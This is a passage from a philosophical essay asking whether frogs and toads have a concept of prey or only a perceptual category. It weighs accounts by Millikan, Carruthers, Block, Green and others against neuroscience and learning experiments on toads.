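2. The frog can be wrong about whether something belongs to that kind.
3. The grouping guides action that suits things of that kind.
4. Grouping things, being right or wrong about them and guiding suitable action are the jobs for which we posit concepts.

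It follows that the frog has a concept of prey, or of whatever else its signal stands for.

The claim that the brain groups unlike things is well supported in toads, but less so in frogs. T5.2 neurons favoured the lengthwise bar even when the toad did nothing, so the toad's brain does more than produce the same tongue movement for different objects. The claim about error depends partly on what the signal stands for, but even Neander, who thinks a healthy frog is right about the pellet, accepts that a damaged one can make mistakes. As for action, hunting small things and fleeing from large ones clearly suits what a toad usually meets.

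So the argument depends mainly on its last premise, and psychologists usually think concepts do more than that premise requires. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, quotes several of them. Ellen Markman wrote that categorisation helps us "to store and retrieve information efficiently". Edward Smith and Douglas Medin wrote that if you know only that an object is an X, you can infer that it has many of the properties of other Xs. Someone who hears that there is a cat in the box will expect it to scratch. If concepts must also store information and support inferences, the argument's conclusion could be false even if everything it says about the frog is true.

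### Recognising the same thing again

Millikan treats concepts as abilities and thinks that animals without language have them, but she does not mean the ability to sort, so her theory supports the case for the frog less than it might seem to. It covers what she calls substances: individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and kinds such as mice. An animal can learn something about a substance on one occasion and rely on it on another. A child who slips on ice today can expect ice to be slippery next winter. The knowledge has to carry over for a reason, such as shared chemistry or common descent, and not by luck. Red squares are not a substance, because we can learn nothing from one red square about the next beyond what holds for red things or square things in general.

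Millikan defines a concept of a substance as the capacity to represent it in thought in order to gather and store information about it, draw inferences and ultimately act. The core of this capacity is recognising the same substance when it looks, sounds or smells different. This matters because most of a thing's properties are hidden most of the time. Sugar tastes sweet only in the mouth, and a cat scratches only when someone disturbs it. An animal that has learned these facts can use them only if it recognises sugar and cats by other signs. It also has to combine what it knows about the same substance. Someone who knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator will not know to look there for food unless she grasps that both facts are about the same stuff.

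Prey probably counts as a substance, though only barely. Flies, beetles and worms have very different bodies, but a frog that found one edible could usually expect the next to be edible too, because they all consist of animal tissue. "Small, dark moving thing" seems more like "red square" than like a substance. If Neander is right that the signal stands for small, dark moving things, the frog may not be tracking anything it could have a concept of in Millikan's sense.

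The frog would also have to learn about its prey. Millikan writes that any animal that "collects practical knowledge over time" of how to deal with particular kinds of thing must have concepts of them. According to *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (2016), frogs and toads learn from dealing with prey of different sizes not to snap at large objects. This could be knowledge about large prey or just a change in what triggers the strike.

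Millikan allows evolution as well as learning to shape the ability to recognise a substance, and suggests that human infants may be born able to recognise faces. So it doesn't matter to her that toads prefer worm-like shapes before they have caught anything. But she also says that thinking of a property takes more than reacting to it. By this standard a frog would have a concept of prey if it learned about prey and used the knowledge, but not if it merely snapped at it. She later remarks that nothing in the frog uses information about what the thing is, which suggests that she would not credit the frog with a concept of prey.

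### What parrots can do

In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels set out to find a standard for having concepts, one that some animals meet and others don't. They distinguish nonconceptual, conceptual and propositional levels of representation. They were answering Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes, who had argued that an animal without language could at most have concepts based on a typical example. Such a concept often can't be distinguished from a trained response to a stimulus, so it is simpler to assume that the animal has only the response.

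Newen and Bartels reply with four conditions that a trained response would not normally meet. An animal with the concept "red" must:

- represent red stably across a range of objects;
- represent other properties of the same objects as well;
- be able to pick out the colour even when nothing about the stimulus makes the colour stand out;
- place red in the right dimension, with the other colours and not with, say, warnings of danger.

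They also borrow Colin Allen's idea that the animal should be able to detect some of its own mistakes in applying the concept. This requirement is weaker than Davidson's, because the animal doesn't need to have the concept of a mistake.

Their best example is Alex, a grey parrot that could classify the same objects by colour, shape or material with about 85% success. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* explains why this kind of flexibility matters. A cue other than the object might only switch the animal between two fixed responses. For the behaviour to be conceptual, the cue has to stand for a category under which the animal classifies the object.

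A toad clearly meets the condition of stability, since it responds to many kinds of prey at different distances and in different directions of movement. It also registers an object's position and size, so it goes some way towards representing the object's other properties. But prey gets the toad's attention by moving, and nothing suggests that a toad can consider an object first as prey and then as something else. Hunger and the mating season change its response to the same object, but they seem only to switch responses on or off. Inhibition between the circuits for prey and for threats also does not show that the toad places prey among other kinds of thing.

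Newen and Bartels say that grey parrots and apes plausibly have conceptual representations. They would probably put the toad on the nonconceptual level, where an animal's states can still represent the world. Newen and Tobias Starzak later proposed criteria for animal beliefs, the first of which was again flexible use of information. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows as animals that have beliefs.

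### Simple minds

Peter Carruthers thinks that honeybees have beliefs and desires. His criterion is how the mind is organised, so a frog does not qualify just because its brain is much larger than a bee's. According to *On being Simple Minded*, perception must supply beliefs, which must combine with separate desires to select an action. Both must be real states with parts, and what the animal does must depend on how the parts fit together. An animal does not have a mind in this sense if its perceptions only set off and steer inborn routines, or if it acts only from trained habit.

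The Australian digger wasp shows how much an animal can do without meeting this requirement. She builds a tower three times her own length over her burrow, then adds a bell that keeps out a smaller, parasitic wasp. If an experimenter buries the tower after she has started on the bell, she keeps building, and the bell ends up half on the ground and useless. If someone drills a small hole in the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it.

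This wasp is a problem for the sorting argument. She treats different towers alike once they reach the right height, she can go badly wrong, and her measuring normally guides her building very well, so she seems to do all the jobs the argument lists. Yet Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, uses her as an example of something that resembles concept use but isn't. He says concepts are the building blocks of thought, so a creature that can't think has none. He has also used the more famous story of the *Sphex* wasp, which inspects her burrow again every time someone moves her cricket. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, calls that a "questionable anecdote".

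Some flexibility is not enough for Carruthers either. Many male crickets wait silently near a singing male and intercept the females he attracts, but a silent male may start to sing if the singers disappear. Carruthers thinks an inborn programme with built-in conditions could produce this switch. The same explanation would work for a toad that hunts when hungry and stops when full or looking for a mate.

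Bees are different because they can use one piece of information for several purposes. A bee that has learned there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive can fly north from the hive when she wants nectar, and the same distance south from the nectar when she wants to go home. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers also cites a radar study by Menzel and colleagues, who caught bees as they were setting out for a feeder and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course they had been about to take, then circled and flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. Carruthers argues that to fly straight to the feeder from an unexpected place, a bee must work out a new course from something like a map.

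He also discusses jumping spiders, which are a better comparison for toads because they hunt by sight. Researchers put a spider on a pole from which it could see prey on one of two platforms. To reach the prey, it had to climb down, which hid the prey from view, and then choose the right trunk to climb. The spiders succeeded, sometimes by first moving away from the prey or passing the wrong trunk. The prey influenced the spider's behavior long after it was out of sight, and T5.2 recordings show no sign of anything similar. But frogs and toads learn to detour around barriers to reach prey, so they may have abilities that don't show up in an ordinary strike.

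### A weaker rule for recombining concepts

Under Evans's generality constraint, a creature has concepts only if it can combine them freely, which seems to rule out bees. Carruthers thinks that free combination depends on a human talent for supposing things, as when a child supposes that a banana is a telephone, and that simpler creatures can think without it. He therefore proposes a weaker rule. If a creature can think that *a* is F, it must also be able to think that some other thing *b* is F, and that *a* has some other property G. A bee probably never thinks about how two possible nest sites lie in relation to each other, but Carruthers replies that this may only be because the question doesn't interest her.

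Not everyone accepts this even for bees. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues that bees don't satisfy the generality constraint and that Carruthers hasn't shown how to identify their individual concepts.

A toad can register prey or a threat on its left or its right, which covers every combination of two kinds and two places. To pass the weaker test, though, these four responses must show real recombination, and they would do so only if the toad used the same signal for prey in both places. Its brain could instead use separate cells for each place on the tectum's map. A house with a thermostat and a smoke alarm in every room also covers every combination of problem and place, but it doesn't combine a concept of smoke with a concept of the kitchen. Ewert's suggestion that T5.2 neurons act together with other cells that signal location is more promising, because what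 the object is and where it is would then have partly separate signals.

Carruthers would therefore probably not credit a toad with concepts on the evidence from prey catching alone. The known route from the T5.2 neurons to the muscles looks much like perception steering an inborn routine. Hunger resembles a desire, but as far as the recordings show, it only strengthens or weakens the response. He would presumably change his mind if a toad could combine what it knew about its prey with different goals.

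### From perception to a separate system

The prey category is so closely tied to vision that we might call it a purely perceptual concept. In *Observational concepts*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes concepts that perception can activate directly, without the help of other concepts. Someone who sees a cat on a chair can think "cat" without working it out from anything else. This sounds like what happens in the frog, but Weiskopf requires both a perceptual analyser that groups things by how they look and a symbol in a separate conceptual system. The analyser can activate the symbol, but the symbol also works without the analyser, as when we plan or imagine something.

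Brain damage can separate perceptual categories from concepts. A patient known as C.K. couldn't recognise objects by sight but could recognise them by touch, describe them in detail and answer questions about how they looked. He still had his concepts but could no longer access them through sight. The separation also lets a person think that something looks like a cat but is really a puppet. On Weiskopf's view, perception groups things that look like cats, while the concept is for keeping track of actual cats.

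The toad's T5.2 neurons, together with the cells that provide their input, would make a good perceptual analyser, which is half of an observational concept. The other half is a state that the toad's vision can activate but that the toad can also use when it sees no prey. The evidence from T5.2 neurons doesn't show that the toad has such a state. Their signal reaches the hindbrain and produces a strike, and Weiskopf distinguishes concepts from direct links like this one, such as the reflex that makes some people sneeze in bright light.

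Quilty-Dunn rejects this demand for use without a stimulus. He holds that concepts are representations of a certain sort, and that in principle having one requires no particular mental ability. He also argues that our perceptual representations of objects already contain concepts, and that these representations probably evolved before animals could use them in inference. On this view, the frog's failure to reason about prey would not count against its having a concept of prey. But he also thinks that these perceptual representations have the structure of propositions, and a burst of firing that means "prey there" may have no such structure. To settle the question on his view, we would need to know how the frog's brain encodes prey, which recordings of how strongly a cell fires don't show.

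### Thermostats and knee jerks

An obvious objection to the sorting argument is that it would also imply that a thermostat has concepts. An open window and a broken boiler both cool the sensor, which then switches on the heating. An ice pack held against the sensor has the same effect, even in a warm room. The knee-jerk reflex raises the same problem, because any sudden stretch of the thigh muscle makes it contract. This helps to keep a person upright when the knee starts to buckle, but a doctor's hammer triggers the same contraction in someone who is sitting down.

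| Condition | Thermostat | Knee jerk | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different causes produce the same inner state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state can be wrong | Yes, with the ice pack | Arguably, with the hammer | Yes, though accounts differ on when |
| The state guides suitable action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to the same thing under varied conditions | No | No | Yes, at different distances and in different directions of movement |
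| It contributes to several different actions | No | No | Yes: turning, approaching and snapping |
| Experience changes how it responds to the kind | No | Hardly | Yes, at least for the size of prey |
| It works without a present stimulus | No | No | Not shown by the T5.2 recordings |

The first three rows are the conditions of the sorting argument, and the thermostat meets them all. A defender might reply that the thermostat makes errors only because an engineer designed it to track room temperature. That may be a good reason to exclude the thermostat, but it doesn't exclude the knee jerk, which evolved, as the toad's prey catching did.

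Some people would accept the result. Gershenson leaves it to the observer to decide whether a drinks machine knows that someone has inserted a coin. Daniel Dennett thinks that we can treat even a thermostat as having beliefs and desires, and that the only question is how useful this is. Carruthers objects that on this approach almost every creature has beliefs, so the claim that an animal has them becomes trivial. Claims about concepts become trivial in the same way, so a frog's concept of prey would be no more interesting than a thermostat's concept of cold.

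A more plausible view is that having a concept is a matter of degree, and that the toad has one to a much greater degree than the thermostat. As the middle rows of the table show, the toad's brain takes account of real size, and the toad uses the same grouping in a sequence of different actions and can learn. But this view abandons the original argument that sorting is enough to give the toad a concept. Nor would these further abilities satisfy Brandom, who requires inference. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* reports that he often compares even talking parrots to thermostats.

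### Prey without a definition

A much weaker objection is that a frog can't have the concept of prey because it couldn't say, even to itself, what prey is. Most people couldn't define gold or a mouse either. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted he was "Uncle Albert". She had mistaken who was in front of her, but the name did not come to include her father. Similarly, two-year-olds who call lions "kitty" may be thinking about cats and getting it wrong, just as a child who is still wobbling on a bicycle is learning to ride it and not learning some other skill.

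Millikan concludes that what a concept covers depends on which real thing the thinker has been tracking and learning about, not on a description in the thinker's head or on everything the thinker would apply the concept to. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, her reply to commentators on the 1998 article, she makes the point by distinguishing concepts from conceptions, as Shea does. A frog could therefore have a concept of prey even if it snapped at pellets all its life.

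Davidson's doubt about the dog and the oak also applies to apes. If an ape pokes a stick into a termite mound, we hesitate to say she believes that the mound contains termites, because she may not distinguish termites from ants. Carruthers answers that we can still describe her thought from the outside, by saying that she believes of the termites that they are in the mound and that she wants to eat them. Experiments can then show where her category begins and ends, as Ewert's experiments with cardboard strips did for toads. Einstein presumably had thoughts that nobody else could have put into words, so a thought can exist even if others can't express it.

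These replies show that the lack of a definition doesn't count against the frog having a concept of prey, but they don't support the claim that it has one, because a knee-jerk reflex involves no definition either.

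## The case that it is a perceptual category and not a concept

As the example of *r* and *l* showed, people can sort speech sounds without having concepts of them. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, thinks we also sort things by sight this way. A frog might likewise see flies, beetles and worms as alike without being able to think about what they have in common.

Philosophers call such representations nonconceptual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans introduced the idea in 1982. He thought that information from the senses becomes conscious only when it reaches a system that reasons and applies concepts. Frogs may not have such a system, which raises the question of whether an animal with no concepts can represent anything. Christopher Peacocke argued in 1992 that it can't. José Luis Bermúdez replied that nonconceptual representations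 can explain what animals without language do, and Peacocke later changed his mind. If Bermúdez is right, the frog's signal can stand for something, and sometimes be wrong, even if the frog has no concept of prey.

### The generality constraint

The best-known test for concepts is Evans's generality constraint, which requires that they recombine. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every *b* she can think about. A thinker with concepts of three things and four properties could therefore form twelve simple thoughts, including some she would never have a reason to form. Evans argues that thinking "*a* is F" uses two abilities, one for thinking about *a* and one for thinking about being F. If someone couldn't recombine them, we would doubt that she had two separate abilities.

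If a frog can think "there is prey in front of me" and can also represent a threat behind it, it should be able to think that there is prey behind it. Toads do turn towards prey off to one side, but they may do this without recombining representations of prey and location. They may instead have a separate prey detector for each direction, like a house with a smoke alarm in every room.

To think "the prey is gone," a frog would have to represent prey when none is in view. The T5.2 neuron's silence can't represent that the prey is gone, because the neuron is also silent when there was never any prey.

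The same problem arises with "not". When a bar moves crosswise, the pretectum inhibits the T5.2 neuron, which then hardly fires. This isn't enough to represent the bar as "not prey", because the neuron would be just as quiet if the toad were sitting in an empty tank. Gross points out in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* that failing to represent something as an object is different from representing it as not an object.

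However, the constraint covers only concepts the thinker already has. A frog without a concept of negation doesn't violate it by failing to think "not prey", just as a toddler doesn't violate it by failing to think that the cat contains carbon. That failure would show that the frog can't do logic, but not that it lacks a concept of prey. An animal with very few concepts could even meet the constraint easily.

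To have concepts of prey, mates and places, a frog would have to be able to think of any particular mate as prey and of any particular fly as a mate, however pointless those thoughts might be. Nothing in the experiments on prey catching suggests that it can.

### Using a concept when nothing prompts it

On Elisabeth Camp's less demanding account, a concept has to combine with a good range of others, though not all, and the animal has to be able to use it when nothing in its surroundings prompts it.

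The second demand helps to explain why the first matters. A frog that represents only what is in front of it has no need to combine "prey" with "left", because when a fly is on its left, it perceives both together. An animal has to combine the parts itself only when it is dealing with something it isn't perceiving, such as food it stored behind a log.

In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck mentions Camp's proposal that some monkeys represent social rank as a branching tree. A monkey that knows one animal outranks a second, and that the second outranks a third, can then work out that the first outranks the third.

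Camp's test doesn't settle whether the frog's prey category is a concept. The test concerns what the whole animal can do, and recordings made while a toad watches a moving bar can't show whether the toad uses its prey category at other times.

### Block on seeing and thinking

Block holds that perception is by its nature nonconceptual, nonpropositional and picture-like, while thought need not be any of these. He defines a concept by its function in reasoning, problem-solving, evaluating and deciding. A perceptual category could therefore stand for exactly the same things as a concept without being one. So even if Withrington is right that the frog's signal stands for prey animals, it doesn't follow that the frog has a concept of them.

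Block uses "nonpropositional" to mean that perceptions lack the structure of sentences. We can think that a leaf is brown or green, but we can't see it as brown-or-green or as not brown. Mandelbaum (2024), in his review *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, considers this the book's strongest argument. He replies that our experience may be a poor guide to the processing behind it, since the visual system uses probabilities even though we don't see them.

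Nobody knows what a leaf looks like to a frog, so we can judge only by how the frog processes what it sees. What researchers know of the toad's circuit supports Block's view. The circuit weighs excitation against inhibition, which requires nothing like the words "or" and "not".

Block uses the term "iconic", or "picture-like", for the way a thermometer represents temperature. A small rise in temperature produces a small rise in the mercury, and higher mercury corresponds to a higher temperature. The words "warm" and "hot" are not related in this way. If T5.2 firing represents how worm-like a shape is, it works much like the thermometer, because the firing increases as a bar gets longer in its direction of movement and decreases as the bar gets taller.

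If the firing stands for prey, the comparison is less apt, because one insect isn't more of a prey animal than another. Gross raises the same difficulty about faces, since nothing is "facier" than anything else. He also notes that a signal's strength might reflect the visual system's confidence that a property is present, rather than how much of it there is. Ewert similarly reads T5.2 firing as a measure of probability. If he is right, the toad may have a perceptual signal that represents a category but isn't picture-like in Block's sense. That would count against Block's general account of perception, but it wouldn't show that the toad has a concept.

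Block's closest example to the frog is the solitary wasp, which sees its prey, tracks it, stings it and stores it in a burrow. He notes that people who define concepts by behaviour might credit the wasp with a concept of prey. He doubts that it has any concepts, because its life is short, its behaviour is stereotyped, and no one has shown that it can learn to repeat an action that brought a reward. Its behaviour isn't always stereotyped, though. In one study of 31 *Sphex* wasps, ten kept re-inspecting their burrows until the experiment ended, but another ten stopped before then.

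Block says only that solitary wasps are good candidates for perceiving without concepts. Frogs and toads are weaker candidates because they live for years and learn which objects are too large to snap at.

### What infants do with colours

Block's main evidence is that infants see colours but often show no surprise when a hidden object changes colour. He argues that between about six and eleven months they see colours in categories but don't normally use those categories in thought.

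In 2005 Anna Franklin and her colleagues showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on a background of a different colour. The infants' eyes moved to the patch faster when the patch and background were blue and green than when they were two shades of the same colour, even though the colour differences were equal on a standard scale. In 2017 Alice Skelton, Franklin and others showed infants of four to six months one colour repeatedly until they lost interest, then showed them that colour beside a new one. The infants preferred the new colour if it belonged to a different category, and often showed no preference if it didn't. The researchers used these preferences to identify five categories, centred roughly on red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Four of the five boundaries match common boundaries between colour words in the world's languages.

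The evidence about thought comes from experiments that hide objects from infants. In 1999 Teresa Wilcox used a screen barely wider than the object that passed behind it, and measured surprise by how long the infants looked. At 4.5 months they looked longer when a box went behind the screen and a ball came out, and at 7.5 months when a toy duck was replaced by a truck, but only at 11.5 months when a red ball was replaced by a green one.

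Wilcox's screen hid the object so briefly that the infants may not have needed to keep it in mind. Block therefore gives more weight to a 2000 experiment by Polly Tremoulet, Alan Leslie and Geoffrey Hall. They showed 12-month-olds one object that came out from behind a screen and went back, followed by a second that differed in shape or colour. When they raised the screen, the infants looked longer if one of the objects had changed shape, but not if it had changed colour.

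Block calculates that the infants had to remember the first object for about four seconds while they watched the second. Purely visual traces would not have lasted that long, so the infants must have used working memory, the short-term store on which reasoning depends. They kept the object's shape there but apparently not its colour.

Jean-Rémy Hochmann tested whether 12-month-olds could use colour to predict something else. He showed them pairs of objects, and when the two matched, an interesting toy appeared on a particular side. The infants learned to look to that side when the match was in shape, but he found no reliable effect for colour. This failure to find an effect is weaker evidence, because a different method might have revealed the ability.

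Brain damage can also impair thinking about colours without impairing colour vision. People with colour agnosia may be unable to name colours or to say whether a blue or a yellow banana is the odd one. Yet their eyes move to a yellow disc on a background of another colour, and many pass standard tests for colour blindness.

The infant findings don't transfer easily to frogs. Firestone and Phillips, in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, warn that it may be risky to generalise from infants' colour vision to the rest of vision, let alone to another species. The training that led infants to notice colour changes also gave colour a use, since they watched an experimenter pour salt with a red cup and pound a peg with a green one. A frog's prey category needs no such training because it is already connected to the frog's behaviour. If frogs can think at all, we would expect prey to be one of the first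 things they think about.

### Green's reply

In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, E. J. Green considers weak conceptualism, the view that we can see a particular shade or shape without concepts, but need a concept of a category to see something as belonging to it. On this view, a frog that saw a fly as prey would have a concept of prey. The infant studies Block relies on would refute weak conceptualism if they showed that infants see colour categories without using colour concepts. Green doubts that the studies show either that the infants see colour categories or that they use no colour concepts.

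Infants may be sensitive to the boundary between blue and green without representing either category. Suppose the visual system treats typical blues and greens as more likely than the shades between them. It would then shift its estimate of every shade towards the nearest typical one. Two shades on opposite sides of the boundary would look more different than they are, and two shades of blue would look more alike. An infant's eyes would move faster across the boundary even if no state in its brain stood for blue in general. In the studies based on boredom, infants compare the new colour with a memory, so the categories might also arise in memory and not in perception.

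Green counts a category as explicitly represented only if some separable part of the representation stands for the category and nothing more specific. The word "green" does this in the sentence "the leopard is lying in the green grass", but in a photograph of the scene, the parts that show the grass as green also show its exact shade.

Toads have a perceptual category in the ordinary sense that they treat different things as alike, but it is unclear whether anything in their brains meets Green's higher standard. T5.2 firing varies with a bar's length and height, and which neurons fire depends on where the bar is. We don't know whether some part of this activity stands for prey and nothing more. Ewert's experiments also don't show whether toads are especially sensitive at the edge of their prey category, because he measured how often they turned towards one object at a time, not whether they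 could tell two objects apart.

Green also argues that infants might think about colours and still not be surprised when a colour changes. They may fail to compare the old colour with the new one. Or they may notice the change and think it unimportant, since things often look different when they move from sunlight into shadow.

A 2009 study by Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser supports Green. They suspected that earlier experimenters had paired striking changes of shape with less striking changes of colour, so they measured which of two objects nine-month-olds looked at first and used the results to find a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted attention equally. They then showed a new group of nine-month-olds an object and hid it behind a screen for two seconds. These infants looked longer when either the colour or the shape had changed, and their surprise lasted through three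 trials for colour but faded after one for shape. Rebecca Woods and Wilcox found in 2010 that even 7.5-month-olds reacted when an object's colour and brightness changed together, though not when only one changed.

These results make it hard to argue that infants under eleven months normally leave colour out of their expectations. But they don't show that infants have colour concepts. Green assumes for the sake of argument that expectations about hidden objects involve concepts, because otherwise none of these studies would be relevant to the dispute.

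The infants had a chance to show that they could use colour, and in some studies they did not use it. Ewert's toads had no such chance with prey, because he recorded whether they hunted the cardboard, and a toad that could also think about prey would have hunted it in the same way.

### Detectors that identify their target

Mandelbaum argues that fast detectors in the brain have to produce concepts. People spot snakes and spiders sooner than most other things, which suggests that they have a special mechanism for doing so. In his view, a mechanism that registered only a snake-like shape would be of little use, because what matters is that a snake is there. Sometimes mistaking a garden hose for a snake is worthwhile, but classifying a hose as snake-shaped has no similar benefit.

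Whether this argument shows that the frog has a concept of prey depends on where the detector sends its signal. A person who spots a snake may shout, freeze, fetch a spade or walk round it, and she needs to know that it is a snake to choose among these. A frog whose signal stood only for a small moving thing would catch just as many flies, as long as the signal led to a strike. Even if the signal stands for prey, it would need a role in thought to be a concept in Block's sense.

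### Beck's two borders

Jacob Beck thinks Block has drawn the border between perception and thought in the wrong place. Block contrasts perception with thought that has the structure of sentences, but some thinking lacks that structure and still isn't perception. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* similarly argues that large parts of cognition depend on picture-like representations.

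Beck's best example is the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower is empty, and if it waits too long, a rival gets there first. The bird needs to estimate

nectar available = rate of refilling × time since the last visit

A flower that refills at two drops an hour should hold six drops after three hours. Experiments with artificial flowers show that hummingbirds time their visits efficiently. The bird isn't perceiving the flower, which is too far away to see. But it could time its visits without sentence-like thoughts, using rough magnitudes that increase and decrease with the quantities they stand for.

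Beck distinguishes perception from the rest of the mind by its dependence on a stimulus. Vision continues only while light keeps reaching the eye, whereas we can remember or imagine things in the dark. Block objects that some judgements depend on a stimulus just as much, such as those we form on first seeing something. Beck answers that these judgements need a stimulus to begin but not to continue. Someone who sees Times Square and then closes her eyes can go on believing what she saw. Block responded to Beck, Gross and Quilty-Dunn in *Responses to Critics* (2025).

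The frog's optic nerve is a very clear case of stimulus-dependence, since a moment of darkness was enough to end a convexity detector's sustained firing. A frog that could remember a fly would have to use some other part of its brain.

Beck once treated perception and cognition as mutually exclusive, but in newer work with Casey O'Callaghan he allows them to overlap. Our ability to recognise a couch is perceptual because we can use it on a couch in front of us, and cognitive because we can also use it to imagine the couch going through a doorway. By this standard, a toad's ability to recognise prey is certainly perceptual, and it would also be cognitive if the toad could use it with no prey in view. But that would not be enough to make it a concept in Block's sense, since the hummingbird passes the same test without anything like a sentence in its head.

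### Where perception begins

Tyler Burge argues that some of the states in the debate about frogs aren't even perceptions. In *Reply to Block* (Burge, 2014), he writes that the first inputs to a perceptual system, and the earliest results of processing them, only register information. These states correlate with features of the surroundings and have the function of doing so, but they are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

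Burge's view conflicts with teleosemantic theories, which explain error in terms of function. If he is right, a state can have the function of correlating with flies and still be unable to misrepresent a pellet as a fly. The convexity detectors are only a few steps from the receptors, so they would probably count as registering something without perceiving it, which would make "perceivers" as doubtful as "bug" in the name "bug perceivers".

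Burge associates perception with constancies, which let an animal track a property of an object while the image on its retina changes. By this standard, the tectal cells of freely moving toads are much better candidates for perception, because they respond to real size and not just to visual angle. Block once agreed with Burge about constancies but no longer does, partly because the eye itself has some constancy mechanisms for colour and it is unclear how much constancy would be enough.

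On Burge's account, perception represents things like bodies, shapes and motion. A toad that sees a worm-like bar would at least perceive a small body moving in a certain direction, which is close to Neander's view of the signal. Perceiving it as prey would take more, but Burge's account doesn't rule this out in principle because, as Gross notes, it allows perception to attribute some kinds. But Burge thinks perception lacks the logical structure of thought, so even seeing something as prey would not amount to having a concept of prey.

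### Applying the tests to the frog

The table gives the result of each test, based on the evidence from prey catching. Other experiments, such as ones on memory or learning, could change several of these results.

| Test | What the prey category would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Combine with every other concept the frog has | Very probably excludes the frog |
| Camp | Combine with some others, and work with no prey in view | Undecided |
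| Block | Serve in reasoning, evaluating or deciding | Excludes the frog, unless turning towards prey counts as deciding |
| Weak conceptualism | Involve a separable state that stands for prey and nothing more specific | Undecided |
| Mandelbaum | Be the output of a fast detector that identifies its target | May include the frog, if the signal stands for prey |
| Beck | Work with no prey in view, which would make it cognitive but not necessarily a concept | Undecided |

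Part of this disagreement is about the word "concept". Even if Gershenson and Block agreed on everything the toad's brain does when a worm goes by, Gershenson would call the result a concept and Block would call it a perceptual category. Block acknowledges that people can use "concept" to cover perceptual categories too, but objects that this hides the difference between categories that are used in thought and categories that aren't.

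Block's definition doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because it relies on words like "deciding". A toad turns towards some objects and ignores others, and its response depends on hunger and season as well as on what it sees. If this is deciding, the prey category helps the toad decide and seems to qualify as a concept. Block would presumably reply that real decisions involve weighing beliefs and desires, but then we would have to ask whether a hungry toad has those.

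Block insists that his dispute with Green, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum is not merely verbal, and the frog case also raises a factual question. Suppose a toad learns something about its prey while hunting, such as where it tends to appear. The toad should be able to use that knowledge for a different purpose without relearning it if its prey category is widely available, but not if the category is available only to the circuits that turn the head and flick the tongue.

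## What frogs and toads can do with the prey category

We can learn which things a toad treats as prey by watching it turn towards strips of cardboard, but not what else it can do with that grouping. Other researchers have let toads eat insects that sting, shown them the same dummy for most of an hour, put fences in front of their food, and hidden the food once the toads set off towards it. None of these experiments directly tests whether a toad can learn something about prey while hunting and then use it for another purpose, but some come fairly close.

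### Bees and the flies that look like them

Toads that have never met a bee will readily eat one. Cott (1936), in *The Effectiveness of Protective Adaptations in the Hive Bee*, reports offering hive bees and no other food to 34 common toads twice a day for a week, after a week-long fast. On the first day 25 of them ate 45 bees. On the fourth day six toads ate ten, and on the seventh none of the 33 remaining toads touched a bee. Ten toads stopped eating bees after a single trial, nine of them after eating only one bee.

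The toads hadn't lost their appetite, because they readily ate mealworms after the experiment. Cott also let 18 of them fast for two weeks and then repeated the procedure. They ate 36 bees, down from 87 the first time, and nine of them refused every bee, compared with two in the first round. So toads quickly learn to avoid bees, and they remember this at least partly for two weeks.

Toads also extend this lesson to insects that resemble bees. In *Experimental Studies of Mimicry. 5. The Reactions of Toads* (1960), Brower, Brower and Westcott reported that southern toads (*Bufo terrestris*) which had learned to refuse bumblebees also refused a robber fly that looks like a bumblebee but has no sting. In 1962 the Browers reported the same for honeybees and harmless droneflies. A toad that refuses a dronefly misses a good meal, which is the opposite mistake to snapping at a pellet.

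The simplest explanation is that a sting makes a toad less likely to snap at anything that looks or sounds like the insect that stung it. Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, describes predators in general this way. A predator often has only an insect's appearance to go on, so it needs a threshold for deciding whether to attack. The nastier the insect, the weaker the resemblance needed to put the predator off. The cue may be quite crude. According to Moore and Hassall, in *A bee or not a bee*, the Browers later found that toads avoided bees and their mimics more when the insects still had their wings, perhaps because the toads were responding to the buzz.

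On a richer interpretation, the toad has learned a fact about a kind of insect and applies it whenever it meets that kind again, which is roughly what Millikan requires of a concept. But the fact would be about bees, not prey in general, and the only evidence for it in these experiments is that the toads stopped snapping. We would have much better evidence that a toad knew something about bees if, after learning not to eat them, it also chose a resting place away from them.

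Other species may behave differently. Oldroyd (2018) notes that invasive cane toads in Australia often gather around commercial beehives, while native frogs do not.

### Feeding from the hand

Experience can also widen the prey category. Ewert describes experiments in which toads learned to take food from an experimenter's hand. A hand is far too large to count as prey for an untrained toad, but here it always appeared with a mealworm. After enough feedings, the toads also hunted large moving objects and lost their usual preference for bars moving lengthwise over bars moving crosswise.

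The change depended on the ventromedial pallium, a part of the forebrain that corresponds to the hippocampus in mammals. When researchers disabled this region after the training, the toads went back to their original preferences, so their inborn way of sorting prey had survived the training. Ewert's working hypothesis is that some cells in the pallium become sensitive to large objects during training and then weaken the pretectum's inhibition of the tectum.

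These toads may have learned to treat the hand as a sign of food without seeing it as prey, just as a dog can salivate at the sound of a bell without mistaking the bell for meat. This would also explain their response to the other large objects if toads generalise from a hand to anything big that moves. Even so, the results show that what a toad hunts is not fixed at birth.

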